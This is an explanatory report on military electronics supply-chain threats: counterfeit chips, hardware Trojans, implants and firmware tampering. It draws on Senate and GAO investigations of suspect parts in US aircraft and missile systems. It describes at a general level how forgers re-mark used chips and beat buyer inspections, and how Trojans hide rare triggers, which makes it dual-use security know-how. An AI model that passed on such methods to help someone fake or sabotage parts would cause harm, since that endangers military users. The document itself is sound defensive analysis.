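# Counterfeit parts, hardware implants and backdoors in military electronics

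## How can a military chip be subverted before it reaches a weapon?

Weapons, radars, radios and aircraft depend on microelectronics: chips, the circuit boards that carry them, and the software inside them. A single weapon can contain thousands of these parts, most of them from commercial industry. One company designs a chip, another manufactures it, others package, test, ship and resell it, and a contractor or military depot fits it to a board. Hardware supply chain security is the study of what can go wrong along this route through accident, fraud or sabotage.

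Armed forces have little leverage over the companies involved. The Defense Science Board (2017), a panel of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, reported in its study of the cyber supply chain that the Department of Defense bought less than one percent of application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs, chips designed for one use) and an even smaller share of commodity electronics. Chip companies also rely on outsiders for much of their work. Karri and Rajendran (2010) described how commercial design software had replaced in-house tools, purchased design blocks had replaced companies' own libraries, and outside firms had taken over fabrication and testing.

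Three problems each need their own evidence: a part that breaks, a part that an outsider can break at will, and a part that lets an outsider direct the weapon. Discussions of the subject often confuse them.

### Kinds of compromised part

A counterfeit part is a part sold as something it is not, typically a used chip that the seller has cleaned and re-marked as new. The seller wants to make money and would prefer the part to work.

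A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit, made during design or manufacture. It has a trigger, which detects some condition or signal, and a payload, which the trigger activates to do the harm. *TrojanLoC* (2025), a paper on locating Trojans in design code, notes that attackers tie the trigger to rare internal states or inputs, so that normal testing is unlikely to set it off. In a "time bomb" Trojan, for example, the trigger is a small counter, and when the count runs out, a few extra gates change the value of one signal.

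An implant is a component or device that someone adds to finished equipment without the owner's knowledge. A backdoor is an undisclosed way past a system's protections. It is not always malicious, since manufacturers sometimes leave one for their own engineers. Firmware is software stored in a device to control its hardware directly, and a firmware compromise replaces or alters that software without physically changing the chip.

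| Kind | Usual intent | Skill and access | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit part | Profit | Low; a supply of scrap chips and a buyer | Early or erratic failure, at a time nobody chose |
| Hardware Trojan | Sabotage or espionage | High; chip-design expertise and access before packaging | Whatever the payload does, from a wrong output to a leaked key |
| Implant | Espionage or sabotage | Moderate to high; physical access to finished equipment | Eavesdropping, remote access or destruction |
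| Backdoor | Maker's convenience, or malice | Low for the maker, high for an outsider who has to find it | Entry to whatever the protection was guarding |
| Firmware compromise | Espionage, sabotage or cheating a test | Moderate; software skill and a way to write to memory | Anything the device's own software could do |

These kinds of subversion can overlap. A Trojan whose payload disables a password check is also a backdoor, and a re-marked chip could in principle carry a Trojan, though a forger of worn-out parts has no reason to add one.

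### One chip's route to a weapon

Suppose a contractor orders a custom chip for a guided missile that takes in position data and sends steering commands to the fins. *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits* (Areno, 2020), a white paper for the chipmaker Intel, divides the life of such a chip into seven stages, from concept to deployment. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US standards agency NIST, adds end of life, when discarded chips often end up in new hardware.

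A missile chip starts as a list of requirements, which the customer, planners, finance staff and designers all handle. CAPEC, a public catalog of attack patterns from the research organization MITRE, describes an intruder who gets into the chipmaker's requirements database and rewrites an entry, so that engineers unknowingly build the wrong thing. The catalog rates this attack as unlikely but severe. The change can be mundane. Trust-Hub, an academic collection of Trojan examples, mentions an altered temperature specification that makes the finished chip less reliable. An attacker at this stage needs to do little research into the chip's final use, because the requirements largely describe it, but many people will read the document and one of them may notice the change.

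Engineers then write the circuit as code, which software converts into a netlist (a list of logic gates and their connections) and finally into a physical layout. Anyone on the design team could add a few malicious lines. Rekhi and colleagues regard the designer as the most dangerous insider, since the designer knows the circuit well enough to pick a trigger condition that almost never occurs. They score the threat from different combinations of insiders on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means that all the relevant insiders are working together. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. The scores are meant only to rank the combinations, not to measure how much worse one is than another. A survey of defenses, *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023), similarly reports that the earlier a Trojan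 enters the design, the broader its impact and the cheaper the attack.

Chip design teams buy some ready-made blocks, such as encryption units, from outside vendors. A vendor who hides a Trojan in a block puts it into every chip that uses the block, and the customer has no golden reference (a known-clean version) to compare against. *Hardware Trojans I* (2018), a set of lecture notes from the University of New Mexico, adds that mathematically proving a block correct works only for small circuits. However, the vendor may not know whether a block will end up in a missile or a printer, because it sells the same block to many customers.

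Attackers can also subvert a chip through the software used to design it. *CAD-Base* (Basu, Saeed and colleagues, 2019) examines this as a separate attack route. The software's developers, the makers of its plug-ins and anyone who breaks into the design network could all tamper with it. Areno describes a tool that secretly adds circuitry to a design that otherwise works, and notes that many plug-ins carry no signature proving their origin. A corrupted tool can also copy design files to an outside server. That theft may matter more than the tampering, because it gives an attacker knowledge of the circuit that people further down the supply chain usually lack.

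The foundry, the factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, receives the finished layout. According to *T-TER* (2019), a paper on defending layouts against tampering, a foundry insider has only the physical geometry, with none of the original code, and must find empty space on the silicon for the extra gates. For the missile chip, the insider would have to work out from millions of shapes which wires carry steering commands. The customer gets back what *T-TER* calls "a literal black box". Rekhi and colleagues think such added circuitry is easier to detect than a designer's Trojan, partly because it requires extra hardware in a layout that is already final.

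Workers then test the chips and seal each one in its package. A corrupt tester cannot add a circuit but can falsify results to hide one, which is why Rekhi and colleagues call testing a security-critical stage. They also hold that nobody can insert a Trojan circuit into a chip after packaging. The Board wrote that an attacker may subvert parts during transport or even in operation, but the two accounts differ mostly in wording. After packaging, an attacker can swap the whole chip, alter the board around it or change the data inside it, but cannot change its circuit.

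The manufacturer then loads keys and fixes settings, a step called provisioning. An insider could load weak encryption keys or tamper with the electrical fuses that lock certain functions before the chip leaves the factory. One function worth locking is JTAG, a standard test port that engineers use to check, debug and often program a chip. An open JTAG port can let anyone with a cable read or rewrite what the chip holds. Neither change requires much knowledge of missiles, though using the weakness later does.

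Distributors, brokers and shippers handle the chip without needing to know how it works. Some brokers are independent distributors, which have no contract with the original manufacturer. A broker knows the part number and the buyer, but often not which weapon the chip is for. Any of these handlers can substitute another part, and most counterfeits enter the supply chain at this stage. A more capable attacker can intercept a shipment and alter the goods. Areno points out that this attacker has an advantage because the most extensive tests are already over.

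The board assembler mounts the chip alongside dozens of others. Areno describes a Trojan component that looks identical to a valid one and passes inspection that is only visual, although its power draw might expose it once it is switched on. An assembler could also alter the board itself. An attacker at this stage knows much more than the broker did, because they can see which parts connect to which.

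A chip can also be subverted through its firmware. Areno warns that devices often store firmware in memory and run it without checking its integrity, so many people along the supply chain could alter it. Loading matters more if the contractor has used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) instead of a custom chip (ASIC). An FPGA leaves the factory as a grid of unconfigured logic, and the customer loads a configuration file that turns it into the desired circuit. Someone who replaces that file can change the circuit without involving a foundry. The US National Security Agency's FPGA guidance, *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), lists this swap among its threats, along with the substitution of doctored FPGA design software. The agency followed in August 2026 with a threat catalog for ASICs, which sorts compromises into 18 categories, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats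 in ASIC development*. Rambus, a company that sells chip security technology, notes that the companion guidance on mitigations does not cover firmware running on the ASIC.

Years later, the missile goes to a depot for repair, and the depot orders a replacement part. The Board considered this repair supply chain the most attractive target for a sophisticated adversary. The suppliers are often new and less closely watched than those who built the weapon, and public requests for bids can reveal which part goes into which system.

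Its reasoning is that an attacker wants both access and a precise effect. The global commercial market is the easiest to get into, but nobody can predict which of its parts will end up in a weapon. The prime contractor's own production chain is hard to enter, but an attacker who gets in has good knowledge of where each part will go. Repair offers some access and some precision. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Levels of Assurance Definitions and Applications* (2022) uses the term "blind attacks" for those that are difficult to target precisely or whose outcome is difficult to control. The Board and Rekhi and colleagues name different weak points but don't contradict each other, because the designer is best placed to hide a circuit in a chip, while the depot's supplier is best placed to get a bad part into a known weapon.

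### Four grades of effect

Engineers usually classify Trojans by what they do to the chip. *TrojanLoC* uses four types: changed function, leaked information, denial of service and degraded performance. For a weapon, it is more useful to classify Trojans by how much an outsider gains, which can be divided into four grades.

Unplanned failure gives an adversary the least control. For example, a weapon's steering chip may fail in flight because it was a worn-out part in a new package. An adversary can't choose when this happens or repeat it.

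Disabling on order lets someone stop the chip at a time they choose. The Board cites a commercial case in which the chip company FTDI used a Windows driver update to disable computers that contained clones of its components. The clone makers had not planned this. An outsider did it with an update channel and a crude command, which only had to make something stop.

A subverted chip can leak data, such as encryption keys or a position, while the weapon works normally, so the owner may never notice. The leak itself does not give an attacker control of the weapon, although a stolen key may make that possible.

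Directing the system is the highest grade and demands much more of the payload. To send the missile to another target, the chip must receive or compute a new destination, produce steering commands that the rest of the missile accepts, and keep doing so while other sensors supply the missile's true position. A chip can alter only what passes through it. A payload that shifts every steering command slightly to the left would make the missile miss, but the attacker would have fixed that effect in advance and could not choose a target later. This is closer to disabling the missile than to directing it, although an engineer would classify both as "changed function".

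Official gradings do not make these distinctions either. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* bases the required level of protection on the national impact of a system's "failure or subversion" and on how critical the component is to that system. Treating failure and subversion together is sensible for deciding how much to spend on protection, since a commander loses the use of a missile battery in both cases, but it is of little help in judging whether anyone could turn the battery against its own side. The Board adds that exploitation of a chip can be hard to tell apart from an ordinary electrical or mechanical fault, so even an investigator with the wreckage may not know which grade of effect occurred.

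### What latent control requires

Latent control is an ability, planted in advance, to make a fielded system obey an outsider later. A kill switch is its most limited form, because it obeys a single order. For any form of it, five conditions must hold together, in the same weapon:

1. Insertion. The attacker must get the altered circuit, component or code into the part. The Board said in 2017 that evidence of successful insertion in US weapons was scarce, though it had seen instances that "may have been unsuccessful attacks".
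2. Survival of testing. The change must pass every inspection and then years of training and maintenance without going off by accident. Exhaustive testing is out of reach for all but the simplest chips, which favors the attacker. Volkswagen's firmware, which recognized an emissions test and ran the engine cleanly until it was over, got through official tests in just this way.
3. Presence in the right systems. The part must sit in weapons that matter to the attacker, in a position where it touches something important, and it must still be there when the time comes.
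4. A way to receive an order. A chip deep inside a missile may have no radio and no network connection, so a signal or a recognizable event has to reach it through whatever the weapon does take in.
5. A useful payload. The effect must be worth having, and for anything beyond disabling, the payload must fit the particular weapon.

The Board describes an attack in four steps: gather intelligence on the target and its suppliers, create the malicious part, insert it, and achieve the effect. It warned that these steps may take years. NSA sorts threats by access, technology, investment, value of effect and targetability. At the lowest of its three protection levels, it expects attacks that need one point of access, public technology and little money, according to an NSA summary reposted on the Cloud Security Alliance's *Top Threats* forum. Neither scheme lists surviving the tests or receiving the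 order to activate as a separate requirement, though a dormant capability could easily fail at either.

An attacker can bypass the first two conditions by exploiting a flaw that nobody planted, since complex chips already contain some. Rowhammer, a weakness in computer memory chips, was present in modules produced from 2010 onward, but researchers published a way to exploit it only in 2015. According to the Board, essentially every computer made in those years had it. The Board thought exploiting such flaws might be the cheapest and least risky way to attack a weapon. But the attacker still needs a way to reach the flaw inside the weapon and cannot choose its effect, whereas a Trojan's author could design the payload to target a missile's steering.

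## What did Congress find in American weapons, and was it sabotage?

The largest public body of evidence on bad parts in American weapons comes from a US Senate inquiry that began in March 2011. Most of it is in the transcript of a November 8, 2011 hearing, *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2012), and in the conclusions the committee released in May 2012 (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2012). Investigators found suspect counterfeits in aircraft, missile computers and thermal gunsights. Most of the parts they described were used chips that someone had cleaned up and sold as new. None of the cases in those conclusions involved a chip that an adversary had altered to attack a weapon, but the tests behind the evidence were not designed to find one.

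### How the investigators gathered their cases

Committee staff asked large defense contractors, and some of the companies that test parts for them, to list every suspected counterfeit they had found over a two-year period. The companies reported about 1,800 cases covering more than a million parts. By industry convention, only the original manufacturer can declare a part counterfeit, so an outside laboratory that finds sanded-off markings calls the part "suspect counterfeit."

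Staff then picked about 100 cases and traced the parts back from buyer to seller. More than 70 percent of the trails led to China. The United Kingdom and Canada came next, and the Senate Armed Services Committee found that both had served as resale points for Chinese parts. A trail usually ended at a trading company, which may have bought the parts from someone else. The Chinese government refused to let staff into the mainland to see the trade for themselves. The tracing therefore identifies sellers fairly well but is much less useful for identifying who re-marked the parts.

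The 1,800 cases can't be turned into a rate for the whole military, because they came from a small group of companies and the number a company finds depends partly on how much it tests. The US Department of Commerce had earlier surveyed 387 organizations in the defense supply chain and counted 3,868 counterfeit incidents for 2005 and 9,356 for 2008, but some of that rise could reflect better detection. Brian Toohey, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that as many as 15 percent of the Pentagon's spare and replacement chips might be counterfeit, but his source was a 2008 magazine article that cited unnamed experts. The committee concluded that the Department of Defense did not know how large the problem was.

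### Four weapons and the parts inside them

The hearing covered three aircraft in detail, along with the Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) system, which shoots down ballistic missiles.

| System | Suspect part | Companies that handled it, in order | Effect if it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SH-60B, a Navy helicopter | Transistors in filters for the night-vision and targeting sensor | Huajie Electronics (Shenzhen), Pivotal Electronics (UK), E-Warehouse (California), Thomson Broadcast (Massachusetts), Technology Conservation Group (a recycler), Texas Spectrum Electronics, Raytheon | No Hellfire missile missions against ships; limited night flying |
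| C-27J, an Air Force transport | Memory chips in cockpit displays | Hong Dark Electronic Trade (Shenzhen), Global IC Trading Group (California), L-3 Display Systems, Alenia, L-3 Integrated Systems | A degraded or blank display |
| P-8A, a Navy patrol aircraft | Chips in the ice detector | An affiliate of A Access Electronics (Shenzhen), Abacus Technologies (Florida), Tandex Test Labs (California), BAE Systems, Boeing | Loss of ice detection |
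| THAAD interceptor | Memory devices in the mission computer | An independent distributor, Honeywell, Lockheed Martin | Probable loss of the missile |

Thomson Broadcast bought the helicopter's transistors in 2008 and later sent them to the recycler as electronic scrap, along with 72 pounds of surplus. The recycler thought the packaging looked original and sold them as new in 2010. Two other customers then turned down parts from the same lot, and a laboratory working for one of them identified the parts as suspect. The recycler did not tell Texas Spectrum, which had already bought its share. Fairchild Semiconductor, whose name was on the transistors, told the committee it believed they were not Fairchild devices. By then Raytheon had delivered three sensors containing them, one of which went to the destroyer USS Gridley in the Pacific.

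L-3 found its bad memory chips because they kept failing. In November 2010 the company noticed that the failure rate for one display chip had risen from 8.5 percent to 27 percent, and that the same part had failed on a military aircraft that June. It had already installed chips from the suspect lot in more than 500 display units for the C-27J and three other types of aircraft. The chips had escaped detection because Hong Dark chose the 18 samples that the American distributor tested. When those proved authentic, Hong Dark supplied more than 10,000 others, which L-3's procedures at the time allowed it to accept without further testing.

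Staff then found that Hong Dark had sold L-3 about 28,000 parts through the same distributor, at least 14,000 of them suspect. The Air Force later put Hong Dark's total at about 84,000 suspect parts across the military supply chain, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Some went into assemblies intended for the Excalibur guided artillery shell and the Stryker armored gun vehicle.

In the P-8A case, a chip fell out of its socket and rattled around inside the ice detector. BAE Systems, which made the detector, examined others from the same lot and found that someone had probably sanded and re-marked them. Parts that should have been identical differed in size. BAE had hired Tandex to find the chips and check them for signs of counterfeiting. Tandex screened the first 50 and shipped the other 250 or so without inspecting them.

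The THAAD parts were discovered when one device failed an acceptance test. Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, who ran the Missile Defense Agency, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the agency and its contractors then had to replace almost 800 parts, at a cost of about $2.7 million. At least one mission computer containing a suspect part had already flown in a flight test, though O'Reilly knew of no test failure caused by a counterfeit. Senator Carl Levin, the committee's chairman, said the parts had entered through one subcontractor, Honeywell, while O'Reilly said they had entered through another, Orbital. Their accounts differed even though this was one of the best-documented cases and both men had prepared for the hearing.

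Boeing and L-3 played down the danger. L-3 said that maintenance records for the C-27J showed no abnormal failures from the suspect parts, and a Boeing engineer had told staff that many used parts are as reliable as new ones. The chipmakers disagreed. Xilinx, whose name was on the P-8A chips, wrote that such devices might work at first but that it would be almost impossible to predict how long they would last. Xilinx has a commercial interest in discouraging secondhand sales, but its explanation fits L-3's own figures. The failure rate tripled in the factory, which gives little reason to trust the parts that passed.

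### Why the military heard so late

In each of the three aircraft cases, the Department of Defense did not know about the suspect parts until the committee started asking. BAE told Boeing about the ice detector in January 2010, and Boeing told the Navy in August 2011. L-3 Display Systems told its customer, the Italian company Alenia, soon after it identified the suspect memory chip. Alenia did not pass the warning to the prime contractor, another division of L-3. The Air Force learned of the problem ten months later, one day before committee staff were due to meet its C-27J office.

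Boeing's delay arose from the split between its commercial and defense divisions. The P-8A is a modified 737 airliner, and the commercial division builds the basic aircraft under civil aviation rules. Engineers there decided that the ice detector needed no action unless it broke. Under their procedures, that decision did not require them to tell the defense division, let alone the Navy. By contrast, Rockwell Collins's July 2010 warning about a suspect part in a P-8A radio went to the defense division, which told the government the same month.

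Contractors also rarely used the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), a Pentagon-run service through which companies and agencies warn each other about suspect parts and the firms that sold them. The Senate Armed Services Committee counted only 271 reports in 2009 and 2010 combined. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys most of the military's spare parts, did not report consistently and kept no list of the counterfeits it had received. More than 650 companies had supplied the parts in the 1,800 cases, and a buyer who rejected a bad batch without reporting it left the seller free to offer it to another customer. The lack of reporting would also have made deliberately tampered parts harder to catch.

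### How a counterfeiter makes and sells a part

Most of the raw material is electronic waste, much of it from the United States. Workers heat each circuit board until the solder melts and the chips come off. Tom Sharpe, vice president of the parts distributor SMT Corporation, visited the Chinese city of Shantou in 2008 and described the trade to the Senate Armed Services Committee. He saw heaps of scrap boards and workers washing chips in a river, then drying them on the bank.

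A forger then sands off the old part number and date code and coats the top of the chip to hide the scratches, a step known as blacktopping. The forger prints or laser-etches new markings, which may make a 1980s chip look recent or a commercial chip look like a military one. Military chips sell for more because they should survive extreme heat and cold. Toohey added that some factories make blank chips and mark them to match whatever a customer orders.

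During this treatment, heat and moisture can separate the layers inside the chip's package, and static electricity can damage the circuit without destroying it. The chip may also be near the end of its working life. Any of these problems can stay hidden through a factory test and then cause a failure under the heat or vibration of use.

To sell the part, a forger has to get it past the buyer's inspection. Parts often come on reels, and buyers tend to test a few from the beginning, middle and end. A forger can cut up a reel of good parts and splice them into those positions on several reels of bad ones. Forgers also keep track of how laboratories test parts. Inspectors used to wipe chips with acetone to see whether a false coating came off, until SMT found a coating that acetone did not affect and published a warning in August 2009. By November 2011, SMT had identified two more techniques,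 one for removing markings without a new coating and another for restoring the surface of ceramic chips.

Shops in Shenzhen sold these parts openly, with cards describing how thoroughly each had been refurbished. Sharpe's interpreter told him that 30 to 40 percent of the parts in the market were counterfeit. The interpreter also said that local manufacturers knowingly bought them at a 70 percent discount, even though up to 15 percent might not work. These percentages are hearsay from one interpreter. People in Shantou told Sharpe they saw the work as a green way to reuse good components. But foreign buyers were told the parts were new.

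American forces end up in this market because they keep weapons for decades after the chipmaker has stopped producing the parts.

### What happened when government investigators went shopping

The committee also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, to test the market by buying from it. GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes how investigators invented a company with a website, staff and business references, then applied to join three online trading platforms for electronic parts. Two accepted it, and none of the three contacted the references.

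The investigators ordered 16 parts in three groups. Seven orders used real part numbers for rare or obsolete military parts. Five used real part numbers but specified a manufacturing date after the last year of production, so no honest seller could have filled them. The last four used invalid part numbers, which committee staff had created by changing the portion of a real part number that describes performance. The investigators requested new parts in original packaging and generally bought from whichever of the cheapest vendors first provided enough information for payment.

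GAO received a part for every order, and none was legitimate. SMT, the laboratory GAO had hired, judged all 12 parts in the first two groups to be suspect counterfeits. GAO did not send the last four, which had invalid part numbers, for testing because no genuine version existed. Forty vendors, all in China, had offered to supply parts for the invalid numbers. Investigators then invented a number unrelated to any real part, and one vendor offered to supply it, but GAO did not buy it.

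In tests like SMT's, inspectors examine the markings, apply solvents, and X-ray the package to see whether chips from one batch match inside. They check the metal in the connecting pins, which should contain at least 3 percent lead in some military parts. They open a few packages and read the markings on the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuit. One memory chip contained dies from a competing manufacturer, marked with a different part number. The genuine chip has been used in at least 41 weapon systems, including Trident submarines and the Peacekeeper missile.

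All 12 parts failed visual inspection, but three passed when the laboratory examined the die. In those three cases, a forger had probably taken the correct chip, or a closely related one, and lied about its age, so the part could work for years.

GAO warned that its sample could not show how common counterfeits were. Its method was also bound to find the worst sellers, because investigators wanted scarce parts and chose among the lowest prices. Vendors in China made up 334 of the 396 that replied and all 13 that won an order. The invalid part numbers are weaker evidence than they may seem, since a vendor could have overlooked the altered portion and shipped the nearest real part. SMT also makes most of its money by selling vetted parts, so it profits from distrust of its rivals. However, the original manufacturers confirmed that several of the date codes were impossible.

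### The 2012 rules and the prosecutions

Levin and Senator John McCain, the committee's senior Republican, added a counterfeit parts amendment to the annual defense bill. President Obama signed a revised version into law on December 31, 2011, as section 818 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2012.

Section 818 made the larger defense contractors responsible for detecting and avoiding counterfeit electronic parts, and barred them from charging the government for the parts or for replacing them. Before this, the taxpayer could pay twice, because many contracts reimbursed a company's costs unless the government could prove that the company had knowingly installed a fake. A year later, Congress relaxed the ban for contractors with an approved detection system, if the government had supplied the bad part and the contractor reported it promptly.

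The section also told contractors to buy from the original manufacturer or its authorized dealers where possible, and otherwise from suppliers that met set standards. The Missile Defense Agency had adopted a similar policy in 2009, and Levin asked O'Reilly at the hearing for the wording of the agency's contracts. By then the agency had inspected 51 independent distributors and rated 61 percent of them a moderate or high risk.

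Contractors now had 60 days to report a suspect part to the government and to GIDEP. Customs officers got clear permission to send chipmakers unredacted photographs of suspicious imports. Since 2008, they had blacked out the codes printed on the chips before sending pictures, to protect trade secrets. Toohey had complained to the Senate Armed Services Committee that manufacturers need those codes to recognize a fake.

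Finally, section 818 created a specific crime of trafficking in counterfeit military goods, with up to 20 years in prison for a first conviction. Prosecutors had previously relied on general trademark and fraud law. They had used it against VisionTech Components, a Florida company that sold Chinese counterfeit chips to about 1,100 buyers between 2006 and 2010. Some customers ordered chips for a system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from hostile ones and for equipment that F-16s use to track enemy radar. The case led to what Toohey called the first felony conviction for trafficking in counterfeit chips, and the company's administrator received 38 months in prison.

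In an early case under the new offense, a federal court sentenced Peter Picone to 37 months in prison in 2015. Picone, a Massachusetts dealer, had sold counterfeit chips from China and Hong Kong for use in nuclear submarines. He and VisionTech were both resellers based in the United States, where prosecutors could reach them more easily than the workshops that had re-marked the chips.

### Was any of it sabotage?

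Profit explains nearly everything the investigators described. A forger who sands down a scrap chip gets paid when the buyer accepts it, whatever happens afterwards. If Sharpe's interpreter was right, Chinese manufacturers were buying the same parts for their own products, which would be odd for a campaign against American weapons.

The parts were also badly suited to sabotage. A saboteur wants a chip that works properly until a chosen moment, but the C-27J chips failed so often in the factory that L-3 investigated the cause, and the P-8A chip fell out of its socket. A worn-out part that fails in combat counts as an unplanned failure, the lowest of the four grades of effect.

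Huajie, the Shenzhen company that sold the helicopter's transistors, could not have targeted a helicopter, because it sold them to a British distributor and they then passed through a broadcasting company and a scrap dealer before reaching a defense supplier. A vendor who answers a direct request for a military part knows only a little more. One of the part numbers GAO ordered belongs to a signal-switching chip used in at least 63 weapon systems, so a forger who recognized the number would still not know whether the chip was going into a gunship, a bomber or storage.

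An adversary could try to weaken the US military as a whole, without targeting particular weapons, by tolerating or encouraging a large trade in unreliable parts. Sharpe thought the Chinese government must have known about a trade conducted so openly, and the committee concluded that the government had failed to act. GAO did not investigate whether officials were complicit. Even if they were, the trade would raise repair bills and make weapons less dependable, but it would not let anyone disable a particular missile at a chosen time.

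Several people at the hearing raised the possibility of deliberate tampering. Senator Scott Brown asked whether any of the counterfeiting was a malicious attempt to breach military equipment, and GAO's chief scientist, Timothy Persons, replied that the question was outside the scope of the investigation. His colleague Richard Hillman said sellers could have motives other than money, but that the vendors GAO had dealt with looked more like a "boiler room operation". O'Reilly warned that a counterfeit part could contain a hidden function that an enemy might activate to disable a missile defense component, and that such a function would be hard to find. But in his written statement he called reduced reliability the "predominant threat", and he gave no example of a part with a hidden function.

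Toohey's written statement gives little support to the idea that anyone had tampered with a weapon. He reported that a Homeland Security official, Greg Schaffer, had admitted to Congress that the Pentagon had bought counterfeit electronics with "embedded security risks". But Toohey named no part or weapon, and the remarks he quoted from Schaffer concerned malicious software on imported consumer devices.

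The lack of a confirmed case is limited evidence against sabotage, because nobody was looking for it. The laboratories checked whether a chip was old, re-marked or the wrong model. They opened some packages and compared the markings on the silicon, which can expose a substituted die but would probably miss a few extra gates. A chip an adversary had made from scratch, with convincing markings and a hidden circuit, might have passed every test GAO paid for.

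Senator Kelly Ayotte asked Hillman whether saboteurs could also use a route this easy for forgers. He agreed that it was a vulnerability, and the evidence supports that view. Vendors filled GAO's orders for parts that did not exist, and BAE received 250 chips that nobody had checked. Anyone able to make a tampered chip could have sold it the same way. The counterfeit trade shows that an outsider can meet the first of the five conditions for latent control, insertion, and can sometimes get a part through routine testing.

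It does little for the others, such as getting the part into the right weapon or sending it a command. A saboteur's work is also much harder than a forger's, because a forger can relabel any old chip, while a saboteur's chip has to do the original's job well enough to stay in service for years. Selling that chip through a disreputable broker also exposes it to the inspections meant to catch fakes.

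Counterfeit network equipment is a better test of Ayotte's concern. A network switch, which directs traffic between computers, runs complex firmware and is already connected to outside networks, so a hidden function in one could receive commands. In *The Fake Cisco* (2020), the Finnish security company F-Secure took apart two counterfeit Cisco switches that had stopped working after a software update. Cisco's switches check at startup that their software is genuine. The forgers had added circuitry that interfered with this check so Cisco's software would run on hardware Cisco had not approved. F-Secure looked for a backdoor, found none, and concluded that the forgers were probably after money.

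That result supports the profit explanation, but it also shows that a forger may, for profit, add circuitry that defeats a protection meant to keep malicious firmware out. Someone with the same skill could have used the same opening to load spying software, and a buyer would have had trouble telling the two products apart. This fraud is therefore much closer to sabotage than selling a sanded-down transistor is.

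Such equipment has reached the military. Onur Aksoy, a Florida businessman, ran a network of companies and online storefronts that sold tens of thousands of fake Cisco devices from China and Hong Kong. A federal court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison in May 2024. According to the US Justice Department, some of the devices ended up in systems supporting fighter jets and other military aircraft. Suppliers had altered older or discarded models to look like newer ones, and had often added components to get around Cisco's checks on software licenses and hardware, much as F-Secure had found.

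Prosecutors said the devices often failed or malfunctioned and damaged their users' networks. They did not accuse Aksoy of planting backdoors, but they did not need to search tens of thousands of devices for backdoors to prove fraud, and F-Secure had examined only two.

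## Why do old weapons depend on the open parts market?

The US military buys chips from brokers mainly because it keeps weapons much longer than manufacturers keep making the chips inside them. It has other ways to replace a discontinued chip, but most of them cost more, take longer or require planning years ahead. An old weapon's spare parts may come from unknown sellers, which gives attackers an opportunity, but its original chips offer less of one because they are simple by modern standards and may not communicate with anything outside the weapon.

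### Decades of service, a few years of supply

Military platforms last for decades, while commercial components last 18 months on average, according to *Military aftermarket suppliers, counterfeit parts, component recreation* (McHale, 2026). That figure is only a rough guide, because it introduces an interview with Rochester Electronics, a company that sells discontinued chips. The Defense Science Board reported that about 70 percent of a weapon's electronics are obsolete or out of production before the weapon reaches the field. This number is also approximate, because it comes from an Army web page about the success of a tool for managing obsolete parts. The mismatch arises because engineers choose chips early in a long development program, and chipmakers stop producing them when commercial customers switch to newer ones.

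Chipmakers once had more reason to accommodate the military because its research money paid for much of the industry's early progress. GAO's *Defense Inventory* reported that by 1995 they were paying more attention to commercial customers, because chip technology was changing quickly and the armed forces were shrinking. In 2017 GAO found that program offices, the teams that manage individual weapons, still handled discontinued parts differently. No department-wide policy clearly required them to act before a shortage began.

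The Navy's AEGIS system, which connects the radar, computers and missiles that defend cruisers and destroyers, first went to sea in 1983. The Navy has since added vertical launchers, a better radar and faster computers, and the system will serve well into this century, according to *Program solves microcircuit obsolescence puzzle*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service. Its older electronics still need chips that nobody sells any more. Over several years, a Defense Logistics Agency program supplied 26,310 newly made equivalents to the military and its equipment makers. Some went to production lines as well as repair shops, so even newly built AEGIS equipment can depend on a discontinued design.

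### Six ways to replace a discontinued chip

Many parts shortages are easy to solve. The Defense Standardization Program Office (2015) analyzed a survey of 28 government and industry organizations that reported 2,885 cases involving electronics. In 43 percent of those cases, engineers found a simple substitute. In 22 percent they made one last bulk purchase, and in 11 percent they switched to a part that the drawings already allowed. Only about 9 percent led to a redesign or a newly developed item or source. However, the results have no category for buying old stock from an independent distributor, so they don't measure how often that happens.

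When there is no ready substitute, a program office has six main options. The table gives average costs from two sources. An older table by the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, provides the first set of costs and the delays. *New DMSMS Resolutions* (Mandelbaum and Patterson, 2022), a briefing by two researchers at the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, provides the second set of costs. DMSMS, short for "diminishing manufacturing sources and material shortages," is the Pentagon's name for the problem. The two sources use different categories, so each row pairs the closest matches.

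| Option | Older average cost | Average delay | 2022 average cost | Who could tamper with the part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime purchase | Not given | Not given | $6,000 | The original suppliers, or someone with access to the warehouse |
| Licensed aftermarket maker | $33,000 | 21 weeks | $302,000 | Staff at the new factory |
| Emulation | $73,000 | 26 weeks | $1.9 million | The designers and makers of the new chip |
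| Board redesign | $1.0–1.1 million | 42–64 weeks | $1.25 million | Suppliers of all the new chips and firmware |
| Salvage | $20,000 | 12 weeks | $75,000 | Anyone who handled the old equipment |
| Independent distributor | Not given | Not given | Not given | Every previous owner, many of them unknown |

In a lifetime purchase, the military orders enough chips from the original manufacturer to last until the weapon retires or gets new electronics. The $6,000 excludes the price of the chips, so a large order can cost far more. Anyone who later tries to tamper with production has little chance, because the factory has already made every part. But a buyer stocking up for AEGIS in the 1980s would have had to guess how many chips would fail over more than forty years. If the guess was too low, the depot would have to buy on the open market again.

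A licensed aftermarket maker takes over supplying a chip with the original manufacturer's permission. It may buy the remaining stock and unpackaged silicon, or restart production from the original design files. An inspector can then compare the new chips with old ones, since the circuit should be the same. But the design files also give anyone at the new factory who wants to alter the circuit a full description of it. The cost is hard to predict. When Mandelbaum and Patterson re-examined the 2014 survey, setting up a new source cost an average of $313,000, or $81,000 without one unusual case.

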